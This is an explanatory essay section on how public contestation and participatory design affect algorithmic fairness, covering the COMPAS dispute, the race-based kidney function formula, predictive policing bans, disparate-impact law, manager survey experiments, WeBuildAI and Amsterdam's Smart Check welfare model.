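Legislatures rarely weigh trade-offs like Virginia's until somebody objects in public. *Contestation* is a public challenge to a system, or to the idea of fairness behind it, through the press, a campaign, a lawsuit or a vote. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that ideas of fairness change, so a scoring system needs some way to respond to those changes and to people's reactions to its decisions. However, a change that follows a protest might have happened anyway, so the useful comparison is with what would probably have happened if nobody had complained.

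### The COMPAS dispute

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), writing for the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The journalists used a public records request to get scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk.

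| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of rearrested people with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analysed the same data and emphasised that a higher score was about equally reliable for both groups. It was slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* says the journalists chose statistics that ignore the difference in base rates.

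The false positive rate equals the odds of rearrest multiplied by the ratio of wrong to correct flags and by the true positive rate. This gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. If only the odds for Black defendants changed, to match those for white defendants, their false positive rate would fall to between 27% and 28%. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about 17 of the 21 percentage points between the groups (or about 15, starting from the white figures). Northpointe was right about the arithmetic, but the base rates measure rearrests, so they also reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

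ProPublica replied that Northpointe had taken the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, rather than that of defendants. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after controlling for age, sex, criminal history and later rearrest. Northpointe said ProPublica's regression models were misspecified.

False positive rates and positive predictive values are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reply mixes them up when it describes 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants with higher scores as misclassified. Those figures are the percentages of defendants without a new arrest who had higher scores. Among defendants with higher scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

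The argument about race also drew attention away from a gender disparity that counts against COMPAS by Northpointe's own standard. ProPublica reported that 61.2% of men in the highest risk category were rearrested within two years, but only 47.5% of women. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would have overestimated the risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

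The theorems about conflicting measures followed within months. They might well have appeared without ProPublica, because psychologists had found similar conflicts around 1970 while debating the fairness of job and university admissions tests. The dispute added a public dataset and a large audience. Hamilton (2019) notes in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* that other scholars credit the dispute with sparking a movement for algorithmic fairness. More than 100 legal, watchdog and minority-rights organisations later signed a statement of concern about risk tools.

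### Did the software improve?

Dolata and colleagues make a stronger claim in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, that COMPAS "was improved based on societal pressure from NGOs". They cite Washington's *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (2017), on how defendants could challenge risk scores in court. Its abstract describes a lawsuit and an academic debate, but no change to the software. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe (renamed equivant in January 2017), rejected the charge of bias "unequivocally" and did not announce any change either.

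There seems to be no good evidence that public pressure improved COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) again finds higher scores and error rates for Black defendants in ProPublica's data, but those data are from 2013 and 2014, so reanalysing them cannot show whether later versions improved.

Public dispute did affect the rules for using the COMPAS risk assessment tool. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin man who had pleaded guilty objected to the judge's use of his COMPAS score because the formula was secret, the score was not about him as an individual, and it took account of his sex. In July 2016, the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the scores but required written warnings. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), judges must bear in mind that the tool's accuracy is not fully validated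 and that it assesses the risk of groups, not individuals. The paper describes the ruling as probably still good law.

Another warning concerns studies suggesting that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, and the opinion cites ProPublica's figures. The lawsuit began years before the article, so the court would have ruled without it, but with less reason to warn judges about race. Washington thinks the ruling did not go far enough, because the court relied partly on the defendant's ability to check the facts that went into the score and ignored how the software calculated the score from them.

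Warning judges about a risk tool may not change many of the sentences they give. In *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After the change, judges confined low-risk people much less often and high-risk people much more often. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed. People could cite these results for or against the tool, depending on whether they care more about reducing incarceration or about equal treatment. The study is observational, so other changes in the courts may have contributed to the results.

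### Race in the kidney formula

In medicine, objections to a formula led to its revision and then to compensation for some of the people it had disadvantaged. Doctors measure kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. They usually estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine. An equation published in 2009 and adopted by many American laboratories also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. It did so because, in the studies behind the equation, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

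The adjustment could delay a transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients with advanced kidney disease can start to build up waiting time once their estimated rate falls to 20. Suppose a patient's estimate is 18 without the adjustment. For a Black patient, the laboratory would report

$$18 \times 1.159 = 20.9$$

The patient would therefore not qualify, although someone of another race with the same age, sex and creatinine would. A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 before the adjusted estimate reached the limit of 20. If kidney function declines by 2 units a year, the extra wait is about 16 months.

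Medical students and the kidney specialist Vanessa Grubbs were among the first to object. They argued that race is a social category and a poor guide to a person's biology, and that the case of a patient with one Black parent shows how arbitrary the adjustment is. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using the adjustment in 2017. Nwamaka Eneanya and colleagues brought the argument to a wide medical audience in the journal *JAMA* in 2019. The following year, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended an equation without race.

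Kidney specialists might eventually have removed the adjustment without this pressure, but they had already passed up one chance to do so. An earlier equation from 1999 also raised the estimate for Black patients, and the researchers who replaced it in 2009 kept a smaller adjustment because it made the estimates more accurate. The adjustment met the usual epistemic standards, but critics objected to the formula's use of race and its effect on patients.

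Their victory meant that some Black patients qualify for a transplant sooner, but some other patients later. Under the 2009 equation, a 60-year-old man with severe kidney disease reached the transplant limit at a creatinine level of about 3.2 mg/dl if he was not Black and 3.6 if he was. The equation that replaced it in 2021 puts the level at about 3.4 regardless of race.

The new equation also changed how accurate the estimates are. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, tested it on people whose kidney function researchers had measured directly. The 2009 equation typically overestimated the rate by 3.7 units for Black people and 0.5 for others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black people and overestimates it by 3.9 for others. The two groups' errors are now about equal in size but opposite in direction, and larger than before for most patients. Doctors also use these estimates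 to set drug doses and decide who may donate a kidney, so a lower estimate does not always help the patient.

### Giving back waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned kidney-function formulas that include race. But OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* acknowledges that patients already on the waiting list still had no way to recover the time they had lost. OPTN's board approved a remedy in December 2022, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. The policy took effect on 5 January 2023 and backdates waiting time for Black candidates if the old calculation had delayed it.

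From then until June 2025, 21,119 candidates had waiting time restored, according to HealthDay, a medical news service. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* puts the average gain at 1.7 years and links the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The researchers compared transplant rates by race before and after the change, so something else that affected Black and other candidates differently could explain part of the increase. The evidence is still much stronger than any for COMPAS, because it counts transplants. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some candidates up the list makes others wait longer. Supporters of the policy would answer that those other candidates had benefited from the mistake.

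Many people got no time back. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible at one transplant centre:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a total of 298.5 years of waiting time, including 21 years for one patient. The 104 without records may have included people just as badly affected. To claim time back, a patient needs an old blood test showing that they would have qualified earlier. Someone who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed is unlikely to have one, so the remedy can miss people who had the worst access to care. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally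 had their waiting time modified in the first year. The rest probably include some candidates who had lost no time, as well as others who could not prove their loss.

Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) note in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that transplant programmes may use any formula without a race-based variable. The transplant network could therefore enforce the change without persuading every hospital to adopt the same equation. It also controlled the waiting list and could order programmes to review their candidates. No single body has such authority over US police departments or courts.

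### Bans on predictive policing

Campaigners against predictive policing have mostly asked for its abolition. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban it. The city had been an early user of PredPol, but its police chief had suspended the software in 2017. Oakland passed a ban in January 2021, although its police had rejected PredPol several years before. New Orleans restricted predictive policing in December 2020. Its police had worked with the data company Palantir, an arrangement that ended in 2018 after journalists revealed it.

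The bans in Santa Cruz and Oakland mainly stopped future police chiefs from simply buying similar software, because officers in neither city were using PredPol when the bans passed. Other cities dropped PredPol without a ban, and its maker closed in 2023. Many patrols would therefore have lost PredPol's maps even if nobody had campaigned.

Los Angeles is a better example of pressure on a system in use. After years of protest by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group, the police department's inspector general reviewed its data-driven programmes and found inconsistencies in how officers picked people for a list of supposed chronic offenders. The department ended that programme in 2019. It also stopped using PredPol in April 2020, but the police chief attributed that decision to cost during the pandemic. Protest probably helped end both, though only the first has a documented sequence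 of complaint, review and closure.

A ban's effect on residents depends on what officers do without the software. In the Los Angeles field trial, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between officers using the algorithm's map and officers using one drawn by a human analyst. Banning the algorithm and keeping the analyst might therefore have made very little difference to who was arrested. A city could expect a larger effect if it also changed what officers did on patrol.

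The European Union's AI Act contains a wider but narrowly defined ban. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

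The ban's definition generally excludes a PredPol map, because it assesses places rather than people. It may also exclude a tool that combines a profile with verified facts about a suspect's conduct, because the assessment no longer rests *solely* on profiling. Such tools can still fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

Campaigners won a partial ban on predictive policing while the law was being drafted. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed tools that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk, but did not ban predictive policing. Civil-liberties groups, including Fair Trials and European Digital Rights, then pressed for a ban. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for one that covered predictions based on location as well as profiling. In the final negotiations, governments and Parliament settled on a narrower ban that does not cover location-based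 predictions, such as patrol maps.

Campaigners in Britain, which is outside the EU, have had less success. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, which reported that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used crime prediction systems. 32 forces had used systems that predict where crime will happen, and 11 had used systems that predict who will commit it. In April, the monitoring group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official data could predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the project was for research only. The Green MP Siân Berry then proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned predictive policing, but the House of Commons passed the bill in June without it.

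The campaign gave the public a much better picture of what police forces were doing, but it did not persuade ministers to stop it. In August 2025 the government announced funding for an interactive map meant to predict where crime will happen in England and Wales, and its police reform plan of January 2026 promised £115 million for AI over three years.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Public dispute can also weaken protection against unfair algorithms. One example is the campaign against disparate-impact liability, which applies even when no one intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted this form of liability in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them.

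Opponents argued against the disparate-impact standard for decades, and in April 2025 the federal government adopted their position. President Trump signed an executive order that made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and began the repeal of related rules. It argues that the standard treats unequal results as a near-certain sign of discrimination, even where no policy is discriminatory and everyone has the same opportunity. It also argues that employers who fear lawsuits will discriminate by hiring on the basis of race to avoid unequal results.

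A company that changes a hiring model only to improve its racial balance could be sued for discrimination, as the city of New Haven, Connecticut, was over a promotion exam it gave firefighters in 2003. The results left no Black candidate eligible for immediate promotion, and the city discarded them because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009.

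Defenders of the disparate-impact standard point out that courts consider not only unequal results but also whether a practice is justified and whether a fairer one would work as well. Suppose two lending models are equally profitable. The first approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and the second approves 58% and 50%. Disparate-impact law gives the lender a reason to look for the second model. If the law covers only intentional discrimination, a lender that uses the first model without looking for a fairer one is probably not liable.

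The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement was well advanced by late 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, told its offices to close disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes that December, and the Department of Health and Human Services followed in July 2026. But workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California let an age-discrimination case against the software company Workday proceed on behalf of older applicants across the country. States can also enforce their own laws.

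The federal rules would probably have stayed without the campaign against disparate impact, since some had been in place for about half a century. It is too early to measure how their removal has affected patients, workers or borrowers, and it may also be hard to measure later, because organisations that no longer fear a claim have less reason to keep figures on racial gaps.

### How managers react to arguments about bias

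Businesses also respond to public argument when no law changes. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) studied the people who decide whether to adopt AI. They ran two studies in January 2020, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience, recruited through an online survey platform.

Each manager considered two cases. In one, a technology company could use software to score job applicants, and 71% of the people the software recommended for technical jobs were men. In the other, a bank's lending software charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest than white borrowers. The existing human process was more unequal in both cases. A third of the managers saw the figures for the human process, another third could click to see them, and the rest were not told about them.

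Before the second case, some managers read an opinion article. One, from *Fortune*, conveyed the view that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. Another, from *Harvard Business Review*, argued that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace. A control group read neither. These were the effects on the managers' answers, in standard deviations:

| | Bias is inescapable | AI can be less biased than people |
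|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to adopt, on a scale | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Recommendation to adopt, yes or no | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.14 |
| Expected chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 (not significant) |

A fall of 0.28 standard deviations would move a typical manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. That is a noticeable shift from one article, but the yes-or-no result was too uncertain to show that more managers would reject the software. The increase in fear of lawsuits was only weakly significant. The evidence for a difference between the two articles is stronger, because they moved recommendations in opposite directions and the gap was far too large to attribute to chance. Promising six months of engineering work on the imbalance did not remove the pessimistic article's effect.

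The largest effect came from plain figures showing how unequal the human process was. Managers who saw them gave recommendations 0.65 standard deviations more favourable to AI than managers who heard nothing about that inequality. This result depends on the two cases used, because the figures favoured AI in both. If the human process had been fairer, accurate figures should have made managers more cautious about AI.

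In the other study, managers read an expert's report for or against the software. Some versions repeated the argument in mathematical notation and came from a physicist instead of a sociologist. These changes made the critical report more persuasive when managers gave a yes-or-no recommendation, but not when they used a scale. The net effect on the favourable report was about 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.27 that Cowgill and colleagues describe as a gain for the favourable report is the difference between the effects on the two reports. The experiment therefore gives little support to the complaint that mathematics mainly helps the people selling AI.

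The survey participants were making hypothetical decisions, and some may never have bought such software. Their answers still suggest how public debate could backfire. Suppose a company's software recommends 29 women for every 100 technical jobs and its recruiters choose 25. If a manager drops the software after reading about bias, four more of every 100 jobs go to men. The company may still feel safer, because nobody can rerun a recruiter's judgement to check it. Cowgill and colleagues warn that abandoning AI in such cases may reduce the risk of a lawsuit without reducing the disparity.

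A critic of the software could reply that the company has alternatives besides the recruiters, such as changing the job requirements or looking for applicants elsewhere, and that public criticism may be the only thing that makes it try them. The experiment let managers choose only between the software and the existing process, so it could not detect this benefit of criticism. It also measured the effect of reading one article once, whereas the kidney campaign lasted for years and involved doctors who could propose a replacement.

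Public debate is more likely to improve decisions when it compares a system's results with those of the alternative. Critics of the kidney adjustment could show what a patient's estimate would be without it, and Amsterdam dropped a welfare-fraud algorithm after comparing its results with those of the city's caseworkers. Most employers could not publish similar figures for their recruiters because they have never checked which applicants those recruiters wrongly reject.

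## What happens when affected people help to design a system

Journalists and campaigners usually examine a system after it has started scoring people. An organisation can consult the people it plans to score earlier, while it is still deciding what to build. It can ask them which measure of fairness to use, what the model should predict, which facts about a person the model may use, or whether to build a model at all. The last question is the hardest to ask sincerely, because the organisation would have to end the project if the answer were no.

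A survey can reach hundreds of people, but each gives it only a few minutes of thought. A workshop reaches fewer people but lets them ask questions, and a standing council can follow a project for years. The city of Amsterdam's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes citizen panels that work in groups of about 12 with trained facilitators, then meet as a whole to agree on recommendations.

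How much power participants get matters at least as much as the format. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, use a scale with four levels, which they take from earlier work by Fernando Delgado and colleagues:

| Form | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions that improve the experience of using the system |
| Inclusion | Supply values that developers build into the design |
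| Collaboration | Decide on the system's features |
| Ownership | Take part throughout and decide what the system is for |

### Which measure do people prefer?

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to find the mathematical measure of fairness that best matches ordinary people's judgements. They showed participants the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each new question based on earlier answers, so 20 questions were enough to identify the measure a person seemed to be using. One hundred people judged predictions of reoffending and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer.

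Statistical parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other measure matched the choices of more than 4%, and the remaining participants followed no measure consistently.

This result is awkward for researchers who consider statistical parity a poor measure. Mulligan and colleagues call the measure "seductively straightforward" and point out that a system can satisfy it by applying different and arbitrary rules to women and men.

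Participants may have followed parity because it is easy to check. They only have to count the flags in each group, whereas comparing false positive rates means setting aside everyone who reoffended and working out two fractions. One participant who followed parity explained a choice by saying the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning who actually did. Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation by giving 20 more participants in each scenario the measures already calculated. Parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario, so effort may explain part of the cancer result.

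The participants were online workers who were each paid $5. Of these, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the American public. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups. In the crime scenario, parity matched the choices of 82% of white participants and 72% of non-white participants, but only about 30 participants were non-white, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

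They also asked people to choose between algorithms that traded accuracy for equality:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants put more weight on accuracy when the stakes were higher, for example when an error could shorten a patient's life. The third algorithm is perfectly equal, but it makes more mistakes than the first for both women and men. Survey participants who choose it do not have to live with those extra mistakes, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if the algorithm's decisions could affect them.

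### Later surveys disagree

More recent studies have found much less support for parity. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), participants assessed a model that predicts surgeons' decisions. For race, their answers gave parity a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for equal errors and 0.42 for equally reliable predictions. Gibin and colleagues asked people to rank what a lender should equalise, and participants ranked equal true positive rates above equal approval rates. Equal true positive rates mean that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

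The wording of the questions may explain some of the conflict. Asking which algorithm is "more discriminatory" draws attention to differences between groups, while asking what a bank should equalise makes people think about who can repay. The type of decision seems to matter too. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions, and equal true and false positive rates for predicting child maltreatment.

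An average can also hide disagreement. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a survey about job-matching software, sorted participants into five clusters by the measures they preferred. Two clusters had no particular preference among fairness measures, and only one of the five tended to prioritise disparate impact, a version of statistical parity.

Lima and colleagues examined political and racial disagreement in two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants read about an algorithm that helped companies choose whom to interview or helped courts decide on bail. Some read that it treated all groups equally. Others read that, among similar people, it favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination, and others that it favoured historically privileged groups.

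Nearly all participants approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated this as positively as equal treatment, while conservatives considered it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, participants from racial minorities supported it, while those from the dominant racial group opposed it. Telling participants that hiring or bail had a history of injustice did not change their views of the algorithm. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

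A survey that only counts votes would settle the bail question the way the majority prefers, even though the minority has more reason to worry about unfair bail decisions. Someone still has to decide whose answers count and how much, and that is the kind of value judgement the survey was meant to take away from developers.

### Being fair and seeming fair

A system can satisfy whichever fairness measure people choose and still seem unjust to them. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for studying this gap in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*. They argue that people judge a system mainly against their *mental model* of it, which is their own idea of what it does and why, and may be incomplete or wrong. People with enough time and motivation might examine the evidence carefully, while others will rely on surface cues, such as whether they trust the institution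 using the system.

The framework also draws on a distinction from the study of workplaces. *Distributive justice* concerns who gets what, *procedural justice* concerns how the decision was made, and *interactional justice* concerns whether people receive respect and an explanation. Most mathematical measures cover only distributive justice. A bank that approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group satisfies one such measure, but if it gives rejected applicants no explanation, they may reasonably feel badly treated.

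Lindermayr and colleagues conclude that a system is fair only if auditors can verify its formal fairness and the people it is used to judge find it fair. Those people need enough information to assess it well. Patients whom the care-management algorithm passed over could not compare their illnesses with those of the patients it selected, so asking them would probably not have revealed the problem. A polite explanation could also make a biased system seem fair. Partly for this reason, the researchers want people's judgements to be "well-calibrated", but their framework is at an early theoretical stage and they have no data yet. They plan workshops and interviews, followed by experiments.

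### Letting models vote

WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, gave participants more direct influence on decisions. It involved 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors such as shops to organisations that distribute it. The charity has to choose a recipient for each donation. A nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people. Gibin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lee's team in which people involved in food donation disagreed about whether efficiency, equality or need should come first, and about how to assess need.

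The researchers did not try to settle this disagreement. They worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff, using a four-step method.

**Each participant built a model of their own priorities.** They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food, and chose which should get the donation. A program estimated from these choices how much weight the person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. If someone would accept 10 extra minutes of driving for a poverty rate that is 20 percentage points higher, their model should give one minute the same weight as two percentage points of poverty.

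**They checked the result.** Participants saw how their model worked and decided whether it represented them.

**The models voted.** For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives more points for higher places. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. For example:

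| Model | Pantry (near, less poor) | Shelter (far, very poor) | School (in between) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Volunteer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Charity employee | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The school wins although only one model ranks it first, because nobody ranks it last. This makes the Borda count good at finding compromises.

**A person made the final choice.** The system gave the charity's dispatcher a list of the highest-scoring organisations.

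Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they considered the process fair. When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making journeys longer. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions.

These results are encouraging, but the improvement in distribution comes from rerunning past donations with a small group of participants. The method also allows some groups to have more power than others. In the example, if donors and volunteers each held 40% of the votes and the other two groups 10% each, the pantry would win with 1.6 points to the school's 1.1. In the real system, the participants set the weights and gave the largest share to the charity's staff. That may have been sensible, since the staff knew the whole operation, but it gave the organisation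 that ran the algorithm the most influence over it.

As Srivastava and colleagues point out, this approach combines people's preferences instead of looking for the mathematical measure that describes them. It gives people choices that resemble real ones, without asking them about false positive rates. It works best when everyone accepts the system's purpose. All the participants wanted the food to reach somebody, and the voting models had no option to reject the use of an algorithm.

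### Amsterdam's Smart Check

That objection was central in Amsterdam, where the city built a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together, with unusual access to the model and its results. The main account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an *MIT Technology Review* article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

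Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), its main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year from facing debt collection and save €2.4 million.

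An investigation is unpleasant even for someone who has done nothing wrong. Officials can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be late. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to a person's score. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. A score above 0.56 sent the application to investigators. The city explained in *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the government's Algorithm Register, that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

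For its measure of fairness, the city chose the *false positive share*, the proportion of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. The aim was to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
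| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows count against the model's treatment of non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was too suspicious of Dutch ones. The city's measure also makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does. If *p* is the share of a group worth investigating, then

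$$\text{false positive share} = FPR \times (1-p)$$

The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, an honest Dutch applicant would still have had a 28% chance of a needless investigation, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance. Honest applicants would probably care more about those chances than about the false positive share.

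### The correction and the council's objection

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city responded by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count for more. Suppose investigators had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. A developer can give each group the equivalent of 50 problem cases by multiplying the Western ones by 1.25 and the non-Western ones by 0.83, then swapping those weights for the cases without problems. The model is then less likely to associate problems with facts that are more common among non-Western applicants.

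The city corrected the model only for nationality, which almost closed the gap in the false positive share. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong and increased the model's bias against full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to combinations of groups, such as migrant women.

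The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, first saw the plan for Smart Check in late 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council was concerned that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was using too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and that such algorithms lacked democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, though Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes.

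The city removed age and some other variables, and carried on. On Gibin and colleagues' scale, the council had some influence over features but none over the system's purpose. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have approved the system, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but that was a poor reason to consult them about the design and then set aside their answer on whether to build it. Elected city councillors had even less say, because they learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

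### The pilot and the decision to stop

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. If 7% was the true rate and the model was otherwise accurate, a score of 0.56 would have meant a real probability of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of flags, but that the reversed bias is harder to explain.

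Chance may be part of the explanation. If the model wrongly flagged 80 people from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% difference would mean 44 women and 36 men, which could easily happen without any underlying bias. In its own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also says that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' findings. The comparison with the old method was weak because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced it during the pilot.

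In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. De Koning and others had wanted to test for about another year.

openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role". The timing supports a more modest claim. The council's advice changed the model's inputs, but the city continued for another 20 months and stopped only after the pilot's results and further criticism from de Zwart. Had the pilot gone well, the council's objection would probably not have prevented the system's use.

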